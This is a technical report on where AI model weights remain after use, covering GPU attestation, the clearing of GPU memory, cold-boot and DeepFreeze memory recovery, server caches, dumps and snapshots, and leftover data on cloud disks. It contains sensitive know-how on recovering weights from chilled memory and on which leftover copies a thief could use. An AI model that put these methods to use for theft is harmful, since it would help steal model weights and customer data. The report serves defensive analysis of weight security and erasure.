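A customer who rents a GPU with the confidential mode off depends on the cloud company's procedures for clearing its memory. A brief search found no public statement from Amazon, Microsoft or Google describing how they clear GPU memory between customers or check that it worked. They may well reset every GPU before renting it out again, since a reset takes little time, but a customer would have to ask the company and trust its answer.

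In NVIDIA's white paper, Nertney writes that NVIDIA works with the large cloud companies to make sure a malicious customer cannot leave a GPU unusable for the next one. This concerns crashes and physical damage. The paper does not settle the question of leftover customer data, which can remain on a GPU that works perfectly.

Customers need to trust the cloud company less when the mode is on, because the GPU itself enforces the reset. But many rented GPUs run without it. Spheron, for example, offers it only on GPUs reserved in advance, not on those rented on demand. On-demand GPUs presumably change hands most often, so they are the most likely to expose one customer's leftover data to another.

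Cloud companies could easily provide better evidence by publishing which event triggers a reset, what happens to a GPU whose reset fails, and the results of regular tests for leftover data.

### What an attestation report contains

The verifier, the program that checks an H100's attestation report, can run in the customer's own virtual machine or as a remote service. The report and its accompanying certificates cover four kinds of information.

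**Device identity.** NVIDIA burns a different private key into every H100 during manufacturing and, according to Nertney, destroys all other copies. The GPU uses this key to certify a second key, which signs the report. Gu and colleagues found that the GPU derives the second key partly from measurements of its firmware, so that key depends on both the chip and the firmware. A chain of five certificates links the signature to NVIDIA. The verifier uses its own copy of the last certificate, in case someone has tampered with the driver that supplies the others. It also checks through an NVIDIA service whether any of the certificates have been revoked.

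**Firmware measurements.** The attestation report has 64 records, each with a hash of a component. A hash is a short number computed from a larger piece of data, and changing the data almost certainly changes the hash. The report also identifies the versions of the driver and the GPU's start-up firmware. The verifier downloads NVIDIA's signed list of the correct hashes for those versions and compares it with the hashes in the report. If they match, the GPU is running software that NVIDIA released.

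**Settings.** Some of the hashes cover the GPU's configuration, including whether it has set up confidential mode correctly. The report also shows whether the GPU is running the mode's developer variant, which reopens some data paths so that developers can test their programs' performance. NVIDIA chose to measure only a selection of important registers because measuring everything in the GPU's memory would take too long. NVIDIA also could not publish a correct hash of the whole memory in advance, since every customer's data is different.

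**Freshness value.** Before requesting the report, the verifier picks a random number of at least 128 bits, called a nonce, and the GPU includes it in the data it signs. Nobody could have guessed the nonce beforehand, so the GPU must have produced the report after the verifier chose it. Without the nonce, a cloud company could keep a good report from last month and send it to every customer. NVIDIA's remote service also stores each nonce for 24 hours and rejects a second request that uses the same one for the same GPU.

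Whether a GPU passes also depends on the verifier's policy. Nertney notes that whoever runs the verifier can accept a GPU with some mismatched measurements if they know the reason. An outsider who sees only the pass or fail result should therefore ask which mismatches the policy allows.

### From a valid report to an empty GPU

Suppose a developer ran a secret model on a rented H100 yesterday and now wants to convince someone that the weights are no longer in that GPU. The developer has a valid attestation report from just before the job began, but it helps only if several other things are true.

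The firmware with those hashes must clear the memory. NVIDIA's papers describe the clearing, and Gu and colleagues watched the driver send the commands, but outsiders cannot read the firmware that carries them out. The same firmware must also have stayed in place until the job ended, and Nertney writes that the hardware prevents changes to it until the next reset. A scrub must also have happened after the job, which a report made before the job cannot show.

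A report from after the job is more useful. The developer could hand the GPU to an outsider, who attaches it to a new confidential virtual machine, starts a session and requests a report with a fresh nonce. The GPU cannot begin a new session without resetting, and the reset scrubs the memory. If the report is valid, the outsider has good grounds to believe that yesterday's weights are gone from this GPU. This is still an inference from how the firmware is supposed to work, since the report has no field for when the last scrub took place. (In a proof of erasure, a later subject, the device instead has to demonstrate that it has overwritten its memory.)

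The outsider has less evidence of clearing if the GPU stays with the developer, because clearing after each job then depends on the driver, which runs in the developer's own virtual machine. Much of the driver is open source, so a developer could in principle build a version that never sends the clearing commands. To rule this out, the outsider would also need an attestation report from the main processor covering the software in the virtual machine, and would have to know what that software does.

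Even a perfect set of attestation reports omits most of what someone would want to know about leftover weights. A report does not list what is in the GPU's memory, what jobs the GPU ran last week or which files those jobs wrote to disk. If the developer copied the weights to an ordinary server on Monday and loaded them onto an attested GPU on Tuesday, nothing in Tuesday's report would reveal the copy on the server.

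An inspector can use the device identities to confirm that 1,000 reports come from 1,000 different GPUs. But the inspector cannot tell whether the developer has another 1,000 GPUs that it left out.

NVIDIA designed the mode to protect a customer from the machine's owner, and it is less suited to protecting the public from the customer. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* offers AI labs a version for whole servers, in which the lab operates and verifies the environment and the server's owner stays outside it. NVIDIA adds in its documentation that the lab's host software and administrators "remain trusted". A lab could use a report from such a server to reassure itself about its cloud company, but a regulator would learn little from it about the lab's staff.

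### Releasing keys only to attested machines

A defender of attestation could reply that attestation doesn't need to find every leftover copy if none of them can be read. The developer would encrypt the weights and distribute only the encrypted files. A key server would release the key only to machines that prove they are in an approved state. Copies of the files could then remain on hundreds of drives without anyone being able to use them.

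NVIDIA similarly argues to companies that want to run proprietary models on their own premises that model providers need cryptographic guarantees that nobody can extract their models from machines the providers do not control. It has also published a design for such deployments that ties the release of keys to attestation.

A confidential virtual machine starts up with the encrypted weights on its drive. It collects reports from the main processor and the GPUs and sends them to the key server. The server checks the signatures, the nonces and the measurements against its list of approved versions, then sends the key in a form only this virtual machine can read. The virtual machine decrypts the weights in its protected memory, then encrypts them again with a temporary key before sending them to the GPU, which decrypts them inside the compute protected region.

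When the job ends, each place where the weights passed through is left with something different:

| Place | What may remain | What protects it |
|---|---|---|
| Drives | The encrypted files | The developer's key, which the key server holds |
| The virtual machine's main memory | Weights that the processor encrypted | A temporary key, which is lost when the virtual machine shuts down |
| The shared buffer between processor and GPU | Weights encrypted for transfer | A temporary key, which is lost when the virtual machine shuts down or the GPU resets |
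| GPU memory | Plaintext weights, until the scrub | The firewall, then the scrub |

This is a strong reply because it reduces the problem from every drive and memory chip in a data centre to the GPUs, which can clear their memory in seconds. It also covers copies that nobody knows about, such as a drive backup that an administrator made and forgot. If the developer destroys every copy of the key, all the encrypted files become useless at once, which is the principle behind cryptographic erase of drives. But the argument depends on several conditions.

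**The key must stay secret.** Anyone who obtains it can decrypt any leftover file, including one on a drive removed from the building years ago. The developer usually creates the key and may keep a copy, which would let it decrypt the weights on any computer. A cloud customer may not mind this, because the model belongs to the developer. A regulator would need either someone other than the developer to control the key, or a key server that runs on attested hardware and records every release of the key.

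**The approved software must not leak the weights.** Once the virtual machine has the decrypted weights, its programs can write them to an unencrypted drive or send them to another server. The main processor's report can identify the software, but somebody still has to examine that software for leaks. The approval must also cover the software's settings, since a harmless program may save a copy of its memory when it crashes.

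**Every GPU that holds a shard must be inside the protected area.** At first NVIDIA supported only one confidential H100 per virtual machine, which is too few for a large model. It later added a mode that protects eight GPUs and the four switches that connect them. According to Gu and colleagues, this mode encrypts traffic between the main processor and the GPUs but leaves traffic between GPUs unencrypted for speed. Someone who intercepted that traffic while the model was running could get plaintext weights out of a machine with a valid report, though these would not be leftover data.

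**The hardware must work as described.** The GPU's protection depends on the confidential virtual machine, which has full control over the GPU. Gu and colleagues list twelve publications since 2022 that found flaws in AMD's and Intel's versions of this technology, and note that fixing such flaws requires timely firmware updates. The key server should therefore refuse machines with outdated firmware. Researchers have also published physical attacks on trusted execution environments, so a valid report is weaker evidence when an attacker has physical access to the machine. Wang and Oswald point out that the security of these environments also depends on trusting the manufacturer. Here that is NVIDIA, which makes the chip, writes the firmware, publishes the correct hashes and runs the service that checks for revoked certificates.

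**The protection must cover every plaintext copy since training.** This is the hardest condition to meet. Training puts plaintext weights in the memory of every GPU used, and checkpoints may add copies on other machines, as in the scheme *TierCheck* describes. Staff then copy the finished model to test it, fine-tune it and convert it to smaller number formats. A thief who finds just one of those copies unencrypted on an old drive does not need the key, however carefully the key server checks the machines that request it.

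To meet the condition fully, a developer would have to train the model inside trusted execution environments, encrypt every checkpoint before it left them, and do all later testing and conversion under the same rules. Rack-scale systems such as Rubin may make this more practical, though a large training run spans many racks and the links between them. A developer with an existing model can start encrypting new copies today, but it would also have to find and erase the copies it made before. No attestation report covers that work, so an outsider would have to judge it from the developer's records.

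## DeepFreeze and the recovery of data from unpowered memory

Data in main memory and GPU memory fades gradually after the power goes off, and cooling the memory makes the data last much longer. Researchers have used this effect to recover encryption keys from ordinary computers and, in 2021, a small neural network from a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. A brief search found no published case of anyone recovering data from a GPU's unpowered HBM.

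### Why memory outlasts its power supply

Main memory and HBM are both DRAM (dynamic random-access memory). A DRAM cell stores one bit as the presence or absence of charge in a tiny capacitor. The charge leaks away, so the computer has to refresh every cell regularly by reading and rewriting it. The usual interval is 64 milliseconds for DDR4, a common type of main memory. *Read Disturbance in High Bandwidth Memory* (Olgun, Osseiran and colleagues, 2023) gives 32 milliseconds for HBM2, an older generation of HBM.

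These intervals are short enough to protect even the weakest cells on a hot day, and most cells keep their charge far longer. A cell that loses its charge settles at 0 or 1, depending on its wiring, so about half the bits of random data are still correct after complete decay. An error rate of 50% therefore means that all the data has been lost.

Leakage slows exponentially as the temperature falls. According to *Errors in Flash-Memory-Based Solid-State Drives* (2017), a DRAM cell that holds its data for 246 milliseconds at 85 °C holds it for 3 seconds at 45 °C, so retention time doubles with roughly every 11 degrees of cooling. If the same rate continued at lower temperatures, chilling memory from 35 °C to −50 °C would make data last about 200 times longer, extending retention from seconds to minutes.

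SRAM (static random-access memory) stores each bit in a loop of transistors that maintain one another's state as long as they have power, rather than as charge in a capacitor. Nino, Minning and Guan (2026) write in *From Temporary Access to Persistent Surveillance* that SRAM keeps very little after even a brief power loss, however cold it is. A GPU's registers, caches and local memory are SRAM, so only the weights in HBM are likely to remain after the power is cut.

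### The 2008 experiments

In *Lest We Remember* (2008), Halderman, Schoen and colleagues measured how quickly memory lost its data without power in six computers made between 1999 and 2007. At normal operating temperatures, the fastest lost everything in about 2.5 seconds and the slowest took 35 seconds on average. The newer machines generally lost their data sooner, which the researchers attributed to denser memory.

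The researchers then cooled the memory of four of the machines to about −50 °C before cutting the power. After 60 seconds at least 99.9% of the bits were still correct, and typically fewer than 1% had decayed after ten minutes. They kept one memory module in liquid nitrogen for an hour, and only 0.17% of its bits changed.

In a cold-boot attack, an attacker either restarts the machine with a small program that copies what remains in memory, or moves the memory modules to another computer and reads them there. Halderman and colleagues used such attacks to defeat several disk encryption products, including Microsoft's BitLocker. They could rebuild nearly any 128-bit key for AES, a standard encryption method, within seconds, even when 10% of the bits had decayed. This worked because the software also stored values calculated from the key, which the researchers could check the key against.

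Weights have no such spare copies, but they can tolerate more damage than an encryption key, which becomes useless if a single bit is wrong. A neural network may still work with some of its weights slightly wrong.

### DeepFreeze: a neural network from a Raspberry Pi

Won, Chatterjee and colleagues (2021) tested this in *DeepFreeze*, using a Raspberry Pi connected to Intel's Neural Compute Stick 2, a USB device that speeds up neural networks. Intel's software can keep the model's files encrypted, but it has to decrypt them in the Pi's main memory before the Pi passes the model to the stick. The researchers took the model from that memory, so their result concerns the host computer, not the accelerator.

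DeepFreeze chilled a Raspberry Pi's memory, interrupted the power and copied the memory after a restart. The Pi's start-up code did not clear main memory, so the old contents were still there. DeepFreeze recovered about 99.96% of the bits at −30 °C, 99% at −20 °C and 62% at −10 °C. The last figure is not much better than the 50% expected from fully decayed memory. The paper calls this memory SRAM, but a Raspberry Pi's main memory is DRAM, and the results fit DRAM.

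The researchers tried the attack on six small networks that sort pictures into ten categories. One was LeNet5, a 1990s design that usually has about 60,000 weights, which take up about 240 KB at four bytes each. Kimi K3's files are more than six million times larger.

Repairing the copy took two steps:

1. **The architecture.** One file described the network's layers in structured text, so the researchers could find and fix damaged words much as a spell-checker would. They recovered the architecture every time, and it told them how many weights to look for.
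2. **The weights.** A four-byte weight has 1 bit for its sign, 8 for its exponent (which sets its rough size) and 23 for its finer digits. An error in the exponent can make a weight enormous or tiny, but trained weights nearly always lie between −5 and 5. The researchers halved any weight outside that range until it fit, and doubled any that were implausibly close to zero. They left the smaller errors alone.

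Repeating the attack and taking a majority vote on each bit did not help, because the errors tended to fall in the same places each time.

The repaired networks worked almost as well as the originals. The largest relative loss of accuracy was 0.5%, so a network that had classified 80% of pictures correctly would still classify 79.6% correctly. The paper's error figures are hard to reconcile, because alongside the 0.04% error rate it lists probabilities for single-bit errors that are more than a hundred times lower.

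Won and colleagues also tested heavier damage, in which 1% of the 1s became 0s and 0.1% of the 0s became 1s. Some networks then lost up to 70% of their accuracy. To repair the networks, the researchers trained each damaged one to imitate the original's answers on pictures from a different collection. With 10,000 unlabelled pictures, the loss fell to between 3% and 8%.

The damaged weights were still useful. For one network, training the same architecture from scratch on a tenth of the original data left a loss of 34%, compared with less than 4% when training started from the damaged weights and imitated the original. But this repair requires querying a working copy of the original. A thief could query a commercial model through its public service, but not if the developer had never released the model or had already withdrawn it.

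### From a Raspberry Pi to a data-centre GPU

HBM is harder to reach than the memory modules that Halderman and colleagues moved between computers, because it sits inside the GPU's package and nobody can unplug it. Olgun and colleagues describe HBM as a stack of DRAM chips on top of a base chip, with vertical connections running through the silicon.

A thief could instead leave the memory in place and restart the GPU, as in the Raspberry Pi attack. This works only if the GPU doesn't clear its memory when it starts. In confidential mode, the H100's firmware clears the memory after a reset. NVIDIA says less about an ordinary start with the mode off, but a GPU with error-correcting memory probably clears it then too. Halderman and colleagues found that computers designed for such memory cleared it at start-up, because reading it before setting it to a known state causes false errors.

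To avoid the firmware altogether, a thief would have to detach the stacks and read them with custom equipment before the data faded. It is uncertain how long the data would last. *ColumnDisturb* (2025) reports tests of DDR4 and HBM2 chips without refresh, but the chips still had power. In one DDR4 module at 85 °C, no cell failed from leakage alone for about the first half second. Another module lost about 416 bits per row in 16 seconds, or roughly 0.6% if its rows had the usual 65,536 bits.

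Memory would probably lose data faster with the power off than it did in the DDR4 tests, where the wires that connect columns of cells stayed at half the supply voltage while the chip was idle. When the researchers repeatedly pulled those wires down towards zero, about 12 times as many bits failed within one second. The wires presumably drop to zero in an unpowered chip too. HBM also sits next to a processor that uses hundreds of watts, so it is hot when the power goes off. It seems reasonable to guess that HBM keeps usable data for a few seconds at working temperature, but the search found no published measurement.

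The number of stacks makes the theft harder still. An H100 has five, so the 32-GPU deployment of Kimi K3 spreads the model over 160 stacks, with about 10 GB in each. A thief would have to chill and read all of them before the data faded, or collect the parts of the model over many thefts.

Even at the Raspberry Pi attack's error rate of 0.04%, a recovered copy of Kimi K3's 1.56 TB would contain about five billion wrong bits. An error within a four-bit weight cannot make it very large, but groups of these weights often share a scaling number, and an error in that number would corrupt the whole group. Won and colleagues left larger networks to future work, so their results do not show how much damage a language model would tolerate.

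The server's main memory is the more realistic target. Its modules are easy to remove, and its caches may hold part or all of the model's files. An attacker would still need to reach the server within seconds of the power going off, or chill the modules beforehand.

### Freezing a chip that still has power

In *Chypothermia*, Khojasteh Dana, Butler and colleagues (2026) kept the chip powered and used cold to stop its clock, the regular signal that times each step of its work. A chip with a stopped clock keeps the values in its registers but can't run the routine that is supposed to wipe secrets when someone tampers with the chip.

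The researchers tested three FPGAs, chips whose circuits the user can reconfigure. Their clocks failed at temperatures between about −100 °C and −176 °C. In another test, the researchers cooled the chip's surroundings only to −36 °C, which slowed its tamper sensor, and then stopped the clock with a sudden drop in voltage. The sensor did not detect the attack, and the researchers woke the chip and read an AES key that was still in its registers.

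An AES key is at most 32 bytes, while one H100's share of Kimi K3 in the 32-GPU deployment is about 1.5 billion times that size. Freezing a GPU in this way might preserve the fragments of weights in its registers. It would not refresh the HBM, so the weights there would survive only if the cold also slowed the leakage of charge from its memory cells.

A stolen key could still matter more than its size suggests if it unlocks encrypted copies of a model.

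### Imprints of old data

Data can also leave a lasting mark on a chip. When a transistor holds the same value for a long time, its electrical properties shift slightly, and an attacker may be able to infer the value after the data is gone. Nino and colleagues describe UnTrustZone, an attack that speeds up this ageing in SRAM and then examines the values the cells take when next powered on. It recovered AES keys from 13 devices, in less than 24 hours each. Khojasteh Dana and colleagues mention Pentimento, a 2024 attack that uses similar ageing in FPGAs rented through the cloud. Both attacks are suited to small, fixed secrets such as keys.

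These methods are poorly suited to recovering weights from a GPU's SRAM. The H100's first-level on-chip memories total about 34 MB, so even a perfect imprint would contain only 0.002% of Kimi K3. The GPU also keeps moving different parts of the model through these memories, so each value has little time to leave an imprint.

HBM is a closer match in one respect, because a running model's weights may stay at the same addresses for weeks. Halderman and colleagues cite earlier advice not to keep a key in one memory location for more than several minutes, to avoid such "burn-in". However, none of these experiments recovered an imprint from HBM, and the next customer's weights would age the same cells in a different pattern.

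### Encrypting, clearing and waiting

*MemShield* (Santucci, Ingrassia and colleagues, 2020) calls memory encryption the main defence against cold-boot attacks. Encryption works only if the key is kept somewhere safer than the memory it protects, so the MemShield prototype encrypts a program's main memory and keeps the master key on the GPU. Many computers also scramble the data they write to memory, mostly for electrical reasons, but *Dataplant* (2019) describes scrambling as insecure against this attack. The H100 does not encrypt its HBM, even in confidential mode.

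Clearing memory when a machine shuts down fails if someone cuts the power first. Clearing it at the next start covers that case, but a thief can move the modules to a machine that skips the step. In *CODIC*, Orosa, Wang and colleagues (2021) propose building the clearing into the memory chip, which would overwrite all its contents as soon as it received power in any machine. They estimate this would take half as long as the best earlier method, but manufacturers would have to change their chips.

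The cheapest defence is to leave the hardware switched off at room temperature. In the 2008 tests, three machines left without power for five or six minutes at normal temperatures had error rates of 42% to 50%, so almost no readable data remained. Newer memory probably loses data faster. An inspector could watch an operator disconnect a server and then wait beside it for ten minutes. This would be good evidence that the server's DRAM no longer held usable weights, but it would not show whether the drives still held any.

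## One inference server: copies in main memory, caches, swap and local disks

This section's example is a Linux server with eight GPUs, 2 TB of main memory and 30 TB of flash storage. It uses vLLM, a common program for serving language models, to run an open model whose files total 1 TB. With ordinary settings, the server puts one copy of the model on a drive, another in main memory and a third across its GPUs. Crashes, backups and features that speed up restarts can add more copies.

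### Downloaded files

vLLM downloads models to the cache folder of Hugging Face's software unless the operator chooses another place. The files stay there when vLLM stops and when the server restarts.

According to Hugging Face's *Hub Local Cache*, each model has its own folder, with the actual files in a subfolder called `blobs` and links to them in another called `snapshots`. Deleting only the links leaves the weights in place. Files from a new release go beside the old ones, so a server that has downloaded several releases may hold several complete versions of a model.

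Some vLLM options use a second set of weight files. One loads weights from files already split into portions for each GPU. Another saves older model files again in the format used by NumPy, a numerical library, so that they load faster next time. Deleting the original download does not remove either set.

If the operator instead keeps the weights on a volume shared across the cluster, as NVIDIA's *Fast Model Weight Loading* describes, the server doesn't need its own weight files.

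### Copies in main memory

By default, vLLM maps the model's files into memory. The program can then use the files as if they were already loaded, and Linux reads each part from the drive when the program first needs it. Linux then keeps that data in the page cache, which uses spare memory to hold recently used file data. vLLM runs one process per GPU, but all eight processes share the same cached copy. After they exit, the data stays in the cache until Linux needs the memory, someone deletes the files or the server restarts.

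A server can hold a whole model in memory without ever storing it on its own drives. If the model's files are on NFS, a common network file system, and fit within 90% of the available memory, vLLM reads them all into the page cache before loading the model. Encrypting the drive does not protect this copy, because Linux decrypts the data as it reads it.

An ordinary user without permission to read the model's files cannot read the cached copy, but an administrator can, and so could a thief who chilled the memory and moved it to another machine. Administrators can tell Linux to drop its page cache, but this frees the memory without erasing it. Starting Linux with the option `init_on_free=1` makes it overwrite memory with zeros when freeing it. vLLM also supports a loader called InstantTensor that reads files with direct I/O, which bypasses the page cache.

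Weights usually pass through pinned buffers on their way to the GPU. These are areas of main memory that Linux must keep in place while the GPU reads from them. NVIDIA describes a loader that reads files into a buffer of adjustable size while it copies finished blocks to the GPU. A small buffer holds only fragments of the model at any moment, and Linux frees it when the program exits.

vLLM's sleep mode makes a much larger copy. It lets an operator free most of a GPU's memory for other work without stopping the server. vLLM's *Sleep Mode* describes two main levels:

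- Level 1 copies all the weights to main memory, so that the model can resume quickly.
- Level 2 discards the weights but backs up most other data that the model placed on the GPU while loading. For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on four GPUs, it frees 80 GiB per GPU and backs up 2.35 GiB, or about 3%. The backup can include numbers calculated from the old weights.

The documentation describes the contents of the weights after a level 2 sleep as "undefined" until the operator loads new ones, but it does not guarantee that anything has overwritten the old ones.

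Shared memory, which several processes can read at once, can also hold a full model. AWS's *Checkpoint Loading Framework Capability*, a design document for Amazon's own AI chips, discusses loading a model's complete set of files there so that each process can read the part it needs. The example model, Llama 3.1 405B, is about 750 GB. Linux presents named shared memory as files under `/dev/shm`. If a program crashes before deleting its files, they stay there until someone deletes them or the server restarts.

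### Weights that stay on the GPUs

The driver normally releases a program's GPU memory when the program exits, according to NVIDIA's *Restore LLM Inference Capacity in Seconds with Shadow Engine Recovery*. The next program has to load the weights again, which is slow for a large model. LMSYS's *Fast Engine Recovery* (2026) reports that starting the serving program took 527 seconds for a model of about 1 TB on eight GPUs, with about 120 GB on each. Loading weights from the drive took 495 of those seconds.

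LMSYS's solution for SGLang, a serving program, is a background program on each GPU that loads the weights and keeps them in GPU memory. A new copy of SGLang can then start using that memory in under a second. vLLM has a similar option, the command `vllm preload`. NVIDIA is testing its own version, which restored service in 7.3 seconds after engineers killed one of two workers, compared with 283 seconds for an ordinary restart.

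With SGLang's version of this feature, GPU memory is freed only after both the serving program and the background program have exited. An operator who checks only that the serving program has stopped could therefore miss a complete, plaintext model, which can stay on the GPUs indefinitely.

Access to the background program also matters, because that program gives the weights to other programs on the same machine through a local socket. LMSYS describes a check that the new program's settings match, and lists security hardening as future work. Until that hardening is done, operators should probably restrict access to the socket as tightly as access to the model's files.

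### Saved GPU states

Another way to restart quickly is to save a running program to a drive and restore it later. NVIDIA's tool cuda-checkpoint first copies the GPU's memory into main memory. A second tool, CRIU, can then write the program's whole state to storage.

NVIDIA combines the two in an experimental product, Dynamo Snapshot. The saved state of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, took up 129 GiB. More than 120 GiB of that was main-memory copies of data that the program had marked as weights. The program can resume on a different machine from the instruction where it stopped. A thief could find a stolen state more convenient than stolen model files, because it includes a serving program that has already started and the thief would not have to work out the model's architecture.

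According to NVIDIA's *Snapshotting GPU Workers*, when the software creates one of these states automatically for a deployment, it deletes the state along with the deployment unless the operator chooses "Retain". A state that the operator creates separately stays until someone removes it. The product mainly supports models that fit on one GPU, and NVIDIA calls its support for several GPUs "highly experimental", so a saved copy of the 1 TB model is possible but unlikely today.

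### Swap, hibernation and crash dumps

When main memory runs short, Linux can move some of its contents to swap, a reserved area on a drive. vLLM's default way of loading weights largely keeps them out of swap. The mapped weight files are already on a drive, so Linux drops their cached pages and rereads them if needed. Linux also cannot swap out pinned buffers.

Weights can reach swap if vLLM uses its "eager" setting, which reads whole files into the program's own memory, or if the weights are in ordinary shared memory. An 8 GB swap area could hold at most 0.8% of the 1 TB model. Any fragments there may survive a restart, because Linux does not overwrite swap when a program exits. Administrators can turn swap off, or encrypt it with a random key that the server discards at each restart.

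Hibernation writes the contents of main memory to swap before the machine powers off. Servers rarely use it. Linux first drops much of the page cache to keep the image small, but the image could still include weights from a program's own memory. The boot option `nohibernate` disables hibernation.

Crashes can produce three kinds of file:

- **A program dump** contains the crashed program's memory. By default, Linux leaves out unmodified data from mapped files, so vLLM's usual page cache copy would not be in it. A dump of a program in level 1 sleep could contain weights. However, systemd, which manages services on most Linux servers, by default keeps no more than 32 GB of each dump, or about 3% of the example model.
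- **A kernel dump** records memory after Linux itself crashes. The usual configuration filters out caches and programs' data. An administrator who removes the filter to investigate a difficult fault could save the whole page cache, including the model.
- **A GPU dump** can include all of a GPU's global memory. NVIDIA's software makes one only if someone has switched the feature on, and a lightweight setting leaves the memory out. Without that setting, dumps from all eight GPUs could together contain the complete model.

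An engineer may also send a dump to a supplier for help with a fault. This would take the weights off the server without anyone intending to share them.

### Containers, backups and training checkpoints

Operators often run vLLM in a container, a package that holds a program and the files it needs. If the weights are part of the container's image, they stay on the drive until someone deletes the image. If vLLM downloads them inside the container, removing the container deletes them. More often, the operator stores the weights in a folder or volume outside the container, where they remain after the container is removed.

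A snapshot of a drive copies whatever files are on it, including model caches that nobody meant to back up. Snapshots can also exist without the customer's knowledge. In the online discussion *DigitalOcean not destroying droplets securely, data is completely recoverable*, a commenter writing for the cloud company DigitalOcean said the company kept a temporary image of each paying customer's deleted server for 24 hours so that it could restore servers customers had deleted by accident.

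Training produces larger files. A checkpoint usually contains the weights and the optimiser's state, the running averages that training uses to adjust each weight. With four bytes for each weight and for each of two averages, a trillion-parameter model needs

$$10^{12} \times (4 + 4 + 4)\ \text{bytes} = 12\ \text{TB}$$

The example server could store two such checkpoints, but a large training run divides each checkpoint among many servers, so one server's drives may hold only part of it. Replicas in other servers' memory, like those that *TierCheck* describes, disappear when those servers restart, while copies on drives remain until someone deletes them. Hugging Face's training software, for example, keeps every checkpoint unless the user sets a limit.

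The table lists the copies of the weights and how to avoid or remove them. Linux and vLLM don't encrypt any of these copies by default, although a cloud provider may encrypt the drives that store them.

| Copy | How much of the model | After a restart | What prevents or removes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloaded files | All | Remains | Delete the model's whole cache folder |
| Page cache | All, if memory allows | Gone | Load with direct I/O, or drop the cache with `init_on_free=1` set |
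| Pinned transfer buffers | Fragments | Gone | End the program |
| Level 1 sleep | All | Gone | Use level 2, or end the program |
| Shared memory | All, in some designs | Gone | Delete the files in `/dev/shm` |
| Background program on the GPUs | All, across eight GPUs | Gone | Stop this program as well as vLLM |
| Saved GPU state | All | Remains | Leave the feature off, or delete each state |
| Swap | Fragments | May remain | Turn swap off, or encrypt it with a temporary key |
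| Hibernation image | Usually fragments | May remain | Start Linux with `nohibernate` |
| Program dump | Usually fragments | Remains | Set systemd's dump storage to "none" |
| Kernel dump | Usually none | Remains | Keep the standard filter |
| GPU dump | One shard per GPU | Remains | Leave the feature off, or use the lightweight setting |
| Container image or volume | All | Remains | Delete the image or volume separately |
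| Drive snapshot or backup | All | Remains, often elsewhere | Exclude model folders, and delete old backups |
| Training checkpoint | All or part, plus the optimiser's state | Remains on drives | Limit how many the software keeps |

### One hour after the job ends

If vLLM stops normally and the example server then sits idle for an hour, the downloaded files are still on the drive. The page cache probably holds a second complete copy, since vLLM has read all the files and 2 TB of memory is enough to keep them. If the operator used a background program, it holds a third copy on the GPUs.

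| Place | Default settings | Background program still running | Default settings, after a restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local drives | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Page cache | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| GPUs | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Complete copies** | **2** | **3** | **1** |

The zero for the GPUs under default settings assumes that the driver has cleared the memory it freed. If it hasn't, the eight GPUs could together hold another complete copy, though an ordinary program might have no way to read it.

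Putting vLLM into level 1 sleep instead of stopping it would add 1 TB of pinned weights to the 1 TB in the page cache. Linux and other programs need some memory too, so Linux would have to drop part of the cached copy.

If the files were on a shared volume, the same server would have one complete copy after an hour, in the page cache, and none after a restart. Shared storage therefore suits an operator who wants servers that are easy to clean. The weights would still be on the shared volume, but the operator would have to protect that one volume instead of hundreds of drives.

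An operator can check much of this. The Linux command `fincore` shows how much of a file is in the page cache, and NVIDIA's `nvidia-smi` lists programs using the GPUs. An outsider without administrator access to the server would have to trust the operator's results. To clean the example server, the operator would stop every program that uses the weights, delete all copies of the files and restart. Even then, data from the deleted files may remain on the drives, and removing it requires drive sanitization.

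### Disks that cloud companies passed between customers

A cloud company can divide one physical drive among many customers, each with a virtual server. When a customer leaves, the company may give their part of the drive to someone else. If nobody has cleared it, the new customer can read the old data by reading the disk directly. Researchers and customers have documented this several times.

Context Information Security's *Assessing Cloud Node Security* (2011) reported finding usernames, passwords, client data and database contents on other customers' disks, but did not name the companies. In April 2012, Technology Decisions' *Dirty disks raise new questions about cloud security* identified two of the four tested companies, VPS.NET and Rackspace, as having the flaw. According to Silicon UK, Amazon and GigeNET passed, and more than 250 cloud companies used the software behind VPS.NET. iTnews'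 *Holes found in Rackspace, VPS.Net cloud services* attributed such flaws to companies omitting protective measures, either by mistake or to improve performance. According to Computerwoche's *Some cloud providers have "dirty disks"*, Rackspace worked with Context on a fix for more than a year. Rackspace said it had cleaned up the remaining fragments and knew of no customer whose data had been taken.

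In early 2013, a DigitalOcean customer searched the disks of new virtual servers for readable text and extracted nearly 18 GB of it. DigitalOcean had wiped disks under its older plans, but the wiping code did not run on its new SSD plans. The company announced a fix on 2 April in *Resolved* (2013) and estimated that the fault had put less than 3% of its virtual servers at risk.

The problem returned at DigitalOcean in December 2013, after the company made wiping optional because wiping slowed the system. VentureBeat's *IaaS provider DigitalOcean finds itself back in security trouble* quoted a user who had recovered someone else's web server logs from the previous day. Customers who managed their servers through other software might not have known they had to request wiping. MITRE's *CVE-2013-6480* records that several versions of one such program, Libcloud, did not request it. In *Transparency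 Regarding Data Security*, DigitalOcean first denied that data had "leaked" between accounts, then called the change a mistake and made wiping the default again.

None of these accounts mentions AI model weights, and a brief search found no later case that does. This is only weak evidence that weights have never been left behind this way, because the cases predate today's large models and weights are harder to recognise than passwords. A search for readable text could still find a modern model, since model files often have plain-text headers. If the file system had stored the file in one continuous piece, the new customer could then copy all of it.

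Encryption prevents this kind of leak only if each customer's data has a separate key. Runpod, a GPU cloud company, tells customers that it encrypts all stored data by default. If a cloud company used one key for a whole drive and decrypted everything automatically, the next customer could still read the previous customer's data.

Customers can test for leftovers by reading the entire disk of a newly rented server before writing to it. If they find only zeros, old data is hidden from them, but the cloud company may not have erased it. DigitalOcean's second fix, for example, included a layer that returns zeros for any part of the disk the new customer has not yet written to. This layer protects customers from one another but does not erase the old data from the physical drive, so someone who removed the drive might be able to read it.

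## NIST SP 800-88 and tests of drive erasure

Deleting a model's files and restarting the server can still leave the weights on its drives. The main US guide to removing such data is Special Publication 800-88, *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST writes it for federal agencies, but companies may also follow it. NIST first published the guide in 2006. Kissel, Regenscheid and colleagues (2014) wrote the first revision, and Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025) wrote the second. NIST released a draft of the second revision for comment in July 2025 and published the final version on 26 September.

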